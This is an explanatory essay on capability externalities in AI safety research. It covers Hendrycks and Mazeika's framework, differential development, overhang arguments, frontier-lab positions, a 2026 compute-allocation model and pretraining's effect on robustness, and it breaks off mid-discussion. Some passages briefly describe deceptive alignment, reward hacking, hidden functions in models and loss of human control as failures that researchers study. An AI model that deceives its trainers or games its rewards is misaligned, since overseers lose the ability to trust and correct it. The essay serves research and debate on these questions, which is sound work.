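# Using the Wider Field's AI Capabilities in Safety Research, and the Risk of Advancing Them

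## What is a capability externality?

A capability externality is an increase in the general capabilities of AI systems that a safety research project causes as a side effect. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit to people who took no part in the activity that caused it, such as the harm from a factory's smoke. The worry is that work meant to make AI systems safer also makes them more powerful, and that the extra power brings its own dangers. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines the term in a guide for researchers who want to reduce existential risk, the risk of a disaster that permanently curtails humanity's long-term potential.

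### Safety research and the wider field

Most current AI systems are models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. The wider field consists of the researchers and companies who build these models and whose main aim is to make them do more things and do them better, rather than to make them safe.

Safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into four areas. Robustness research helps a system withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research helps detect hazards, including malicious use and functions that someone has hidden inside a model. Alignment research is meant to make the model itself less hazardous, for instance by countering dishonesty or power-seeking. Systemic safety research deals with a model's surroundings, such as its operator's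 computer security or the quality of political leaders' decisions in a crisis.

The two groups train the same kinds of model and often test them on the same data, so results pass easily between them.

### General capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean such things as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and the ability to make a series of decisions in typical environments. They say "typical" because no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over every problem that mathematics can define (the no free lunch theorem of learning theory). A model can therefore be general only with respect to the kinds of tasks people actually encounter.

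A checklist at the end of their paper lists what the notion covers. Some entries concern handling information: prediction, classification, generation, data compression and state estimation (working out the present condition of something from incomplete data). Others are reasoning, planning, research, optimisation and sequential decision making. Several concern learning: efficiency, scalability, supervised learning, self-supervised learning (in which a model learns from raw data without human labels) and recursive self-improvement (in which an AI system improves its own design). The rest are helpfulness, informativeness, carrying out clear instructions, pursuing open-ended goals and access to the internet.

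Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave the same list in a 2022 post but excluded specialised capabilities for downstream applications, such as climate modelling. A better climate model improves one application without improving a system's other abilities. The boundary is not always clear, since a team might improve its climate model by inventing a training method that works equally well on language. That method would still belong on the list. Including helpfulness and instruction-following is also open to dispute, because many researchers regard both as goals of alignment.

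### Models A, B and C

Safety goals are usually too vague to optimise directly, so researchers choose a safety metric, a measured quantity that stands in for the goal. One such goal is anomaly detection, which means identifying unfamiliar inputs. For example, a system that reads chest X-rays should refer a scan unlike any in its training data to a doctor instead of guessing. The safety metric might be a score for how well the system separates unfamiliar scans from ordinary ones.

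Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the externality with a diagram that plots general capabilities against a safety metric. A researcher who starts from model A can raise the safety metric alone, which gives model B, or raise both the metric and general capabilities, which gives model C. The numbers below are invented, and model D is an addition to their diagram.

| Model | General capability score | Safety score | Safety score divided by capability score |
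|---|---|---|---|
| A (starting point) | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| B (safety alone) | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| C (both together) | 75 | 50 | 0.67 |
| D (mostly safety) | 66 | 50 | 0.76 |

B and C have the same safety score, so a paper that reported only that score would make them look equally successful. But C also gained 15 points of general capability, while B gained none. That 15-point gain is C's capability externality.

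Suppose also that the line from A to C is the ordinary trend in the field, so that each extra point of capability brings two thirds of a point of safety without anyone working on safety. The wider field would then have reached a safety score of 50 as soon as it reached a capability score of 75. Differential progress is the progress on safety beyond what capability gains would have brought anyway. It is zero for C and the full 10 points for B.

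Model D meets only one of the two standards that Hendrycks and Mazeika offer. At its capability score of 66, the trend predicts a safety score of 44, so D is 6 points above the trend, but it also has a capability externality of 6. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers in general to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which D does. For those who want to be more cautious, they recommend avoiding capability externalities, which D fails to do. People who agree on every number in the table can therefore disagree about whether to publish D, depending on which standard they apply.

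The last column deserves little weight. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "safety-capabilities ratio" loosely, and the two scores share no unit, so rescaling either one would change the ratio. Measuring an externality in a real project is a separate and harder problem.

The diagram also compares finished models, but much of the effect on the world comes from methods. A single copy of model C on a university server changes little, but if the method for turning A into C is published, a company can apply it to a model thousands of times larger. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore want researchers to check whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities", which is a broader test than checking the model the experiment produced.

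### Why greater intelligence is mixed for safety

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the effect of greater intelligence on safety mixed, and say that capabilities will eventually be necessary for humanity to reach its full potential. A more intelligent model can avoid failures that a weaker one would not, and might help people make wiser decisions. It can also do more damage if humans lose control of it or someone uses it maliciously.

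They support this with an argument from moral philosophy, citing Aristotle and Hume. Philosophers have long distinguished intellectual virtues from moral ones. An agent may be knowledgeable, quick-witted, inquisitive and rigorous without being honest, just, kind or reluctant to take power. Improving an agent's intellectual virtues therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement in its moral ones.

That argument shows that capability and safety can change independently, but not how often they do. In several of the paper's own examples, they improve together. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general body of data before being trained for a particular task, made models more accurate and also improved various measures of robustness and monitoring. A better world model (a system's internal picture of how its surroundings work) makes an agent more capable and less likely to cause unintended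 side effects. An optimiser that looks further ahead can reach harder goals, but it may also act more prudently and avoid irreversible steps.

Work on a safety goal can also advance general capabilities, even when the goal sounds purely about safety, as truthfulness does. Hendrycks and Mazeika break truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy means having correct beliefs about the world, and any gain in it is a gain in general capability. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so answers to which it gives a 70 per cent chance are correct about 70 per cent of the time. Honesty means that a model's outputs agree with what it internally represents as true. A project that raises truthfulness through accuracy resembles model C, while one that works on calibration or honesty is more likely to resemble model B.

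Calling the effects "mixed" also leaves open whether their total is good or bad. Someone who believes that more intelligent systems are safer on balance could treat a capability externality as a benefit, while someone who believes that the world needs more time to prepare will treat it as a harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika's main claim is that a researcher cannot show a reduction in total risk by reporting a safety metric alone, and it doesn't depend on either view.

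### Where the idea came from

The reasoning is about twenty years older than the term. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, someone will probably break a ban on it, and that for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. Governments and researchers have some influence over how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. Bostrom proposed using that influence to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of others. He called this differential technological development.

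In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant having defences in place before many independent powers acquired the means of attack. Bostrom treated developments that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, except when responsible countries made them, because those countries could use them to stay ahead of potential enemies. Model B is roughly comparable to a vaccine, and model C to one of these neutral developments.

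The parallel has a limit, since Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that an early superintelligence could help with the other threats. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the same paper when they urge safety researchers to improve safety "differentially", yet they advise those researchers to leave general capabilities to others. People can therefore agree to favour protective work and still disagree about which work is protective.

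Bostrom's proposal reached philanthropy in the following decade. GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015) set out early thinking at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that was weighing which areas of science to accelerate. GiveWell kept a default presumption that technological development is good and acknowledged that it had little ability to predict the effects of speeding up particular areas. Writers also widened the idea beyond technology. EA Forum's *Differential progress* defines its subject as hastening progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases it, and presents Bostrom's proposal as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

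Hendrycks and Woodside applied the principle to individual research projects in Pragmatic AI Safety, the 2022 series of online posts that contains their list of general capabilities. They thought that older, mathematical safety research had made little progress and would not absorb many new people. Newer work on deep learning systems gave quicker feedback, but it was often hard to separate from capabilities research. They wanted safety research that thousands of ordinary machine learning researchers could join, and at that scale small externalities would add up. Minimising them was one of the approach's three principles. The others were to adopt the working habits of machine learning, with its small measurable problems and anonymous reviewers, and to consider the social and organisational causes of accidents.

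Hendrycks and three co-authors had already surveyed many of the same research problems for academic readers in 2021. Hendrycks and Woodside explained in the fifth post that many of those readers would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, so the posts explained the motive that the survey had left out. The paper with Mazeika appeared as a supplement to the sequence.

This version is less demanding than Bostrom's. It includes no plan to slow anyone else down, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against treating safety and capabilities research as opposed to each other. It also treats general capability as a single quantity. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* instead distinguishes between AI capabilities, and proposes limiting only the most dangerous while encouraging the most helpful, such as those that would help human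 decision-makers keep up with rapid change.

### Using, adapting and advancing

A safety researcher can use, adapt or advance a capability, but only advancing it is a capability externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw part of this distinction when they discuss value clarification, a proposed line of research into AI systems that do moral philosophy. They write that this work "should utilize existing capabilities and avoid advancing general research, truth-finding, or contemplation capabilities".

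A researcher in that area uses a capability when she asks an existing language model to find inconsistencies in an ethical argument. The model is the same afterwards, and nobody else's models have improved. She adapts a capability when she trains the model further on several thousand ethical arguments that philosophers have marked for validity. The resulting model is better at one narrow job and perhaps slightly worse at others. She advances a capability when she decides that the model reasons too poorly for philosophy and devises a training method that improves its reasoning on every subject. Her purpose has not changed, but programmers, chemists and weapons designers can all benefit from the method.

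Hendrycks's own work includes an example of simply advancing capabilities. By his own account, he spent a week on general capabilities early in his career to gain the freedom to choose his own research, and in that week he created the GELU. The GELU is an activation function, one of the small mathematical operations inside a neural network. It can be used in networks built for any purpose, and developers of language models later adopted it widely.

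Most of the hard cases arise in adapting, because a technique developed for a narrow purpose may work broadly. If the philosopher's marked arguments teach the model to check each step of any proof, she has advanced AI reasoning without meaning to. Use can also advance capabilities unintentionally. If a researcher discovers and publishes a way of phrasing questions that gets much better answers from an existing model, everyone who works with that model has a more capable tool, even though she hasn't changed the model itself.

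## Why use what others build instead of building it for safety's sake?

When a safety project needs an ability that no existing model has, the researchers can try to create it themselves or work on other problems until somebody else does. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise them to wait. People who build frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, reply that waiting would keep safety researchers away from the systems that matter most. Much of the disagreement is about when safety research is most productive and how long it will have before AI becomes dangerous.

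### The argument for relying on the wider field

Hendrycks and Mazeika object to improving AI reasoning, truth-finding or contemplation as a way to study long-term safety problems, because advancing general capabilities is "obviously not neglected". They rank research problems by how much one more researcher would add, which depends on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Researchers tend to neglect a problem when solving it brings companies no quick profit, when most researchers lack the skills for it, or when it concerns rare disasters. None of this is true of general capabilities, which companies sell and most of the field knows how to improve.

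They also hold that many important safety problems don't require a better model. Hendrycks and Woodside gave two examples in 2022. Work on adversarial robustness, the ability to resist inputs designed to fool a model, had almost never raised a model's ordinary accuracy. Researchers studying how to detect unfamiliar inputs mostly looked for better warning signals without changing the models. Researchers who work on such problems therefore lose little by not trying to improve capabilities.

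The remaining premise is that safety researchers can wait for others in the field to improve capabilities and then use the results. This works when companies publish their methods or let outsiders use their models. It works less well when a company keeps its best system to itself, and much of the case against waiting is about that possibility.

To put this advice into practice, Hendrycks and Woodside recommended that researchers keep a list of ideas that don't work yet but might after capabilities increase or the field changes in some other way, and revisit it periodically. They compared this to a rule of thumb among startup investors, who ask what has just become possible.

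Such a list might have helped early researchers on RLHF. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, also wanted to try debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. He expected interesting results from models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but later judged that he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the work meant to follow RLHF went poorly with GPT-3 and succeeded only with later models. Christiano still defends his early research, but the argument against its impact that he finds most compelling is that he and his colleagues could have waited for others to do it and meanwhile studied methods that worked on small models.

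Better models do not remove the need for safety research. Hendrycks and Woodside plotted the accuracy of image classifiers against their ability to detect unfamiliar images. The two rose together, but extending the trend to perfect accuracy gave a detection score of only about 88, where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100, so researchers still had to find methods to close the gap.

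They also conceded that there may be more reason to accept externalities if safety progress ever becomes impossible without increasing capabilities. But they rejected spending years on general capabilities to begin studying one safety problem. Their argument therefore depends on the state of the field, and someone who accepted it in 2022 could later reject it without changing their principles.

The premise about neglectedness also implies, awkwardly, that a safety researcher who advances capabilities by accident adds little, because so many people already work on them. Christiano argues this on the grounds that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, and that extra work on capabilities has diminishing returns. Suppose a field has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and each safety researcher contributes a tenth as much to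 capabilities as a capabilities researcher does. Together, the safety researchers then add one thousandth to what the capabilities researchers contribute.

That average could mislead if a few ideas account for most progress. Hendrycks and Woodside believe that a small share of research produces most of the value, and Christiano acknowledges that the details of a particular case can overturn his general expectation. So the number of people in the field is a good reason not to choose capabilities as a research subject, but a weaker reason to fear every side effect. That fear is more justified for a training method that any company could adopt than for a narrow experiment.

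### The case for doing safety research at the frontier

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains why it works on frontier models. It expects many of the problems that most concern it to arise only in systems near human level, and it considers them difficult or impossible to work on without such systems. It also says that large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes change suddenly and unpredictably as they grow.

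Researchers also need a capable model to test some safety methods, such as debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. They can learn little about whether either method could work from a model that cannot follow an argument or recognise a faulty answer. Anthropic also wants to observe how safety methods change with scale, because it is concerned about future models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, it expects that only work on large models can produce compelling evidence of it.

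The company admits that this creates a difficult trade-off. Research with a safety motive might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier". Anthropic said it tried to limit the harm by generally not publishing its capabilities research. It also said it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it publicly only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

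Most of these reasons support having access to large models, which does not always require building them. An outside researcher can test a finished model for dishonesty if its developer permits it. But studying how dishonesty develops during training requires intermediate versions of the model, control over the training and a great deal of computing power. A developer can refuse to provide any of these, or withdraw them when the results are embarrassing. Anthropic also wanted an organisation that could put new safety research into real products quickly, which an outside group cannot do for it. The case for building is therefore strongest for experiments on training and for safety measures that have to be built into a working product.

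Building also has a drawback, which is that it makes safety research depend on commercial and technical success. *The Checklist*, a later AI safety plan written from inside Anthropic, states that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. It lists ways to lose that access: failing to find enough computing power, botching a major training run, or missing an important change in methods. Anyone who accepts this has a safety reason to help with almost any capabilities project at the company.

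Another argument is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It appears in what is evidently a later company text, which describes Anthropic's position as "a calculated bet". kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes the text to mock it, pointing to the company's military work.

Hendrycks and Mazeika had already answered a bolder version of this claim, that a team with the purest motives must race ahead and build strong AI first. They found it "highly dubious" that anyone could reliably sustain a large lead, and doubted that a lead would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives two reasons why a lead in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as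 the best humans in every cognitive domain, might not last. AI companies cannot yet stop well-resourced states from stealing their models, and competitors can also catch up by training their own models on the leader's outputs.

These replies do not fully answer Anthropic's case, which requires being near the front but not having a large lead. But Anthropic's bet assumes that one more competitor will not make the others hurry. If it does, all safety researchers will have less time.

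### Late research and the overhang

Christiano gives two reasons why safety researchers should not try to delay AI by holding capabilities back. One is that he expects the great majority of effective safety work to come when people use systems much closer to posing a risk. Researchers could use such systems to study interesting forms of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers intended. The systems might also exhibit deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. Researchers learn more about these failures from a system that has them than from arguing about them in advance.

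Hendrycks and Mazeika lean toward the opposite view. They cite a 1984 report on aircraft for the United States Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. They also point to the internet, whose designers left security until later, which still causes problems for users. The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an aircraft design stays in use for decades, while an AI company trains a new model every few months and can revise its choices each time. Early decisions about what to measure and which precautions count as normal probably last longer than early decisions about any one model.

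Christiano's other reason is the overhang, a stock of unused potential that builds up while progress is slow and then makes later progress faster. Money is one example. Suppose companies would pay 10 billion dollars to train a model once they understood what AI could do. Their spending could then jump tenfold if they were already spending 1 billion, but a hundredfold if caution had held it to 100 million, and in that case researchers would meet much stronger models with less warning. These figures are invented, but Christiano does say he would prefer a world in which training a transformative AI system costs 10 billion dollars to one in which it costs 1 billion.

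If developers avoid making models useful, the public also underestimates them for longer and then corrects its view more abruptly. Christiano thinks these effects together would cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

The overhang argument applies more to some resources than to others. Chips and money that go unused this year are available next year. A training method that nobody has invented can't be saved up in this way, although a field with more chips and money might find it quickly. The argument also depends on how much progress is held back. If safety researchers contribute one thousandth of capabilities progress, their restraint hardly delays AI and hardly creates an overhang. The argument therefore matters much more for proposals to slow the whole field than for one researcher deciding whether to publish a method.

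### How long each generation of models lasts

Faster progress brings better models for safety research, but it also replaces them sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view that alignment research depends on frontier progress because stronger models are better objects of study and may do some of the research themselves. They then argue that if a race doubled the speed of development, researchers could use the models at each level of capability for only half as long before stronger ones replaced them. All else being equal, researchers would make less safety progress at each level, and would have made less in total by the time any given level arrived.

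An example with invented numbers shows how this combines with Christiano's claims. Suppose AI passes through four generations before it becomes dangerous, and each generation doubles what safety researchers achieve in a month, from 1 unit to 2, 4 and then 8. The last column shows the results if every month is worth 1 unit instead.

| Months with each generation | Total months | Safety progress if each generation doubles its monthly value | Safety progress if every month has equal value |
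|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 | 180 | 48 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 90 | 24 |
| 18, 18, 6, 6 | 48 | 126 | 48 |
| 6, 6, 18, 18 | 48 | 234 | 48 |

Halving every period halves the safety progress, from 180 units to 90, even though researchers get the strongest models 18 months earlier. If danger depends on capability, the two schedules should be compared at equal capability, and the slower one is better. Comparing them by date favors the fast schedule, which has produced 90 units after 24 months while the steady one has produced only 36. But by then the fast schedule has also reached the dangerous level, and the steady one still has two more generations to go.

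The third schedule represents an overhang, with delay in the early generations followed by rapid progress through the later ones. It takes as long as the steady schedule but produces 126 units instead of 180. The last schedule spends less time on the weak generations and more on the strong ones, and it produces the most. So Christiano can be right that early delay isn't worthwhile, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that speed leaves less time for safety research. Both views support spending more months with the models that come just before the dangerous ones.

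The example holds the amount of research per month fixed for each generation. If a company ran twice as many AI researchers for half the time, the loss could disappear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to have the opposite effect, because fierce competition would draw people and AI systems from safety to capabilities.

They add that much safety research is useful only if developers can stop when it finds a danger. A test that reveals a dangerous ability does little good if the company will release the model anyway. Some of the necessary work is also not technical. Legislatures need time to deliberate and governments need time to negotiate, and a better model does little to speed up either.

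The argument applies to capability externalities only on a much smaller scale. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about racing nations, and their example doubles the speed of development. A single safety project could not do that; Christiano guesses that his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The argument still shows that any such days come out of the time available for safety research, and that days when AI is near the dangerous level of capability may be worth more than the average day.

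### A model of where safety research should get its computing power

Spending longer at a given level of capability also leaves more time for something to go wrong. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes both effects in one mathematical model. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a company that divides its computing power (compute) between capability research, safety research and serving customers. A regulator wants more compute for safety and must decide whether to take it from customers or from capability research.

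The model covers a takeoff period, which runs from the automation of coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed it lasts 18 months, with 50 per cent of compute going to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months. The danger is a permanent loss of human control, and its probability in any month follows from this equation:

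hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the risk from each month spent at the current level of capability, and k is the risk from each step up to a higher level. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard from then on. If H is the total hazard over the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Gan's central risk figure, a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also runs the model with 25 per cent. Both figures are assumptions, not estimates, so the comparisons between policies are more informative than the absolute levels.

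#### Slower research and growing compute

If the company halves the share of compute it gives to capability research, progress in the model at first drops to about 71 per cent of its former pace, because research speed depends on the square root of compute. If total compute stayed constant, the takeoff would end 7.5 months late. But total compute keeps growing, so the slowed company has more of it in the later stages, and the delay is 4.1 months. Growth cancels almost half of the delay, which is a modest version of the overhang that Christiano describes.

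Gan also finds that an overhang can help in one case. After a complete pause, the company has more compute and passes through the dangerous levels of capability faster. Spending fewer months at those levels reduces the kind of risk that h measures, so an early pause can lower the total hazard even if nobody learns anything during it. Christiano would object that researchers need those months. The model can represent this objection only in part, because its baseline assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability.

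The case for slowing down therefore depends on how productive safety research is. With the baseline figures, a small addition to safety compute reduces the hazard by 25 per cent more if the compute is taken from capability research rather than from customers, because safety knowledge then has longer to accumulate before each new level. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, the comparison reverses, because the extra months of exposure outweigh the extra learning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example includes the learning that a slower schedule allows but not the added exposure.

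#### What the policies achieve

The regulator limits how much service customers may lose, and no stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. If customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, the company can raise its safety share from 5 to 14.8 per cent of compute throughout. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 per cent. Spending most of the safety compute early lowers it to 51 per cent for the same loss of service, because knowledge gained early makes all the later stages safer.

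The table gives the lowest probabilities that Gan found with policies that can change over twelve stages. In the last two columns, the policies can also cut capability research. These columns differ in whether customers can use the compute freed when the takeoff ends.

| Services that customers give up | Only customers pay | Research may also pay; customers can use the freed compute | Research may also pay; customers cannot use it |
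|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

At the smallest sacrifice, slowing capability research adds less than one percentage point of safety. Devoting more resources to safety, and doing so early, is what matters there. At the largest sacrifice, slowing research cuts the remaining risk by about a third or a half, because customers have so little compute left that taking more from them would be a very large sacrifice.

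The advice to spend early need not conflict with Christiano's view, because this takeoff begins when AI can already automate coding, and its early months would count as late in his account. Gan also calculates that the advice could reverse only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the takeoff, which someone who shares Christiano's view of late research might well expect.

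In one variant of the model, some safety compute also advances capability, a capability externality that Gan calls a spillover. A regulator who must fix the shares before knowing whether the spillover exists does noticeably worse than one who knows. The difference reaches 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe risk when the sacrifice is smallest and customers can use freed compute. In the variants without spillovers, not knowing how well safety research works adds at most 0.15 points. The spillover is more important to know about because it changes how much delay and lost service a given policy causes, and therefore how much safety the regulator can require without causing too much of either.

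The model omits much that matters to the dispute. It includes regulation of only one company and represents rivals only by the limit on delay. Its baseline also assumes that danger ends with the takeoff. When Gan lets danger continue afterwards, a fixed policy at the smallest sacrifice leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 per cent. The model supports the claim that slowing capability research can increase safety, but it can't be used to estimate how much safety a real company would gain.

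### What the laboratories said in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of pacing frontier AI development. According to Gan's summary, he wants developers to use the time gained from slower progress for safety research. ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that he proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

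In these statements, the two companies move closer to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum by treating time near the frontier as something that safety research needs and competition uses up. They do not adopt Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to leave capabilities to others. Anthropic held in 2023 that safety researchers must work on frontier models, which they could still do if the frontier advanced more slowly. The promise to admit evaluators also does not limit how fast anyone advances capabilities.

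Six AI and chip companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with internal control teams, independent auditors and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research. The AI Futures Project has proposed stricter terms, including minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, and a monthly limit on risk.

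Anthropic's own accounts give some idea of how closely a frontier company's spending matches its safety argument. In its 2026 registration statement, a filing for investors that Gan cites, the company calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and reports that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities. At least 73 per cent of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, including research, model development, internal use and free users. If most of that was capability research, Gan's model implies that extra compute for safety should come from that research rather than from serving customers. The company estimates, from rough labels for a single week, that safety work received about 6 per cent of its research compute.

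## What has safety research gained from capabilities built by others?

Leaving general capabilities to the wider field makes sense only if safety researchers can make good use of the results. Apart from models that write tests or run experiments, they have had some success with pretraining, the transformer (the network design behind current language models), models that write out their reasoning, and models with published weights (the numbers a network learns in training). The evidence varies in quality. Controlled experiments show what pretraining contributed, but the evidence for the transformer's part in the history of RLHF is mainly one participant's recollection.

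### Pretraining and self-supervised learning

Computer vision researchers adopted pretraining because it saved time and labelled data. By 2019 its value looked doubtful, because it seemed only to speed up training. Kaiming He and two colleagues had found that models trained from scratch caught up with pretrained ones if they trained for long enough, even with a tenth of the images in a standard collection.

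In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) looked for benefits of pretraining that accuracy scores don't measure. They pretrained image classifiers on a shrunken version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, then trained them briefly on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 tiny images, in 10 and 100 categories respectively. They compared these classifiers with ones trained only on CIFAR images.

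| Measure (per cent) | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 87.3 | 87.1 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Accuracy under attack | 45.8 | 57.4 | 24.3 | 33.5 |
| Detection of unfamiliar images | 91.5 | 94.5 | 69.4 | 83.1 |
| Calibration error | 6.4 | 2.9 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Error after training on wrong labels | 28.7 | 15.9 | 55.4 | 39.1 |

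The attacker in the second row may change each colour value in an image by at most 8 steps out of 255, and picks the changes that mislead the classifier most. An ordinary classifier gets no attacked images right, so the classifiers in the first two rows had undergone adversarial training, which is training on attacked images. This lowers accuracy on ordinary images somewhat. The detection score is the probability that the system rates an unfamiliar image as more anomalous than a familiar one. Calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The last row shows the average error across eleven levels of label corruption, from no training labels replaced with random ones to all of them.

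Pretraining improved every safety metric but hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images. On these figures, the pretrained classifier resembles model B, which improved only in safety. This is partly because the test used balanced, well-labelled data, on which pretraining could add little accuracy. Pretraining is a general capability method, and on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some categories were much rarer than others, it cut total error from 23.7 to 8.0 per cent.

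Off-the-shelf pretrained networks had little resistance to attack, so the researchers had to train on attacked images both during pretraining on ImageNet and again on CIFAR. To check whether the network was just recognising pictures it had seen before, they also removed 153 ImageNet categories related to CIFAR-10. In a smaller network, this lowered accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point.

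A second paper from the same year borrowed from self-supervised learning, which other researchers had developed because human labels are expensive. Spyros Gidaris and colleagues had trained networks to predict how far an image had been rotated, a task for which the computer can generate its own answers. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) added this task to the training of ordinary classifiers. The classifier learned to identify the object in each picture, while a second output learned to predict whether the picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A zebra's stripes look much the same upside down, so the network has to learn something about the animal's shape to predict the rotation.

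The extra task raised average accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur, fog and similar effects from 72.3 to 76.9 per cent. Accuracy under attack rose from 44.8 to 50.4 per cent, and the detection score rose from 91.4 to 96.2. Accuracy on clean images rose by 0.8 points in the first experiment and fell by 0.7 points in the second. The extra task did not require more data or a larger network.

In a harder test, the researchers trained a network on a single CIFAR-10 category and tested whether it could flag pictures from the other nine. A version that predicted both rotations and shifts of position averaged 90.1, compared with 87.3 for a detector trained on a large collection of outliers. On 30 ImageNet categories the gap was much wider, 85.7 against 56.1. The researchers acknowledged that a detector scoring 85.7 still makes many mistakes.

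### What pretraining does not fix

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness (2020)* later extended the comparison to language. Pretrained transformers were far better at recognising unfamiliar text than models without pretraining, which were often no better than chance. Pretraining on more varied text improved robustness to new kinds of input, but using larger models did not seem to help.

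In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) tested pairs of similar datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, large pretrained transformers raised the best detection score from 85 to 96. On genetic sequences, the score rose from 66 to 77. Also showing the system one example from each unfamiliar category raised the image score to 98.7.

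Scores like these may overstate how well the method works. *From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* points out that a pretrained model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data. Fort and colleagues had pretrained their image models on a much broader version of ImageNet, which probably included many pictures like the supposedly unfamiliar ones. A hospital that wants to catch a scan unlike anything in the training data can't count on such overlap. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models (2026)* describes even very large models as limited by their training data and prone to confident mistakes outside it.

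Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) give the most careful account of the limits in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They tested 78 image classifiers trained from scratch and found that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures predicted accuracy on altered versions of the dataset. They then measured how far 55 pretrained classifiers rose above that trend. This measure, called effective robustness, is analogous to differential progress.

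Some pretrained classifiers scored well above the trend on sketches of ImageNet objects. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs that closely resembles the original, the best of them exceeded the trend by only 1.80 percentage points. The largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images, so a lack of scale probably doesn't explain the small gain.

A simple mathematical case suggests a better one. Take a classifier that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that the training examples vary in some directions and not at all in others, and that there is a single best set of weights for the directions in which they vary. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that training then ends at

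final weights = w* + P(w₀)

Here w* depends only on the training data, w₀ is the initial weight vector, and P keeps only the part of w₀ in directions in which the training examples never vary. Pretraining changes w₀, so it can change how the classifier handles inputs unlike any in the training set, but training overwrites its influence on everything else.

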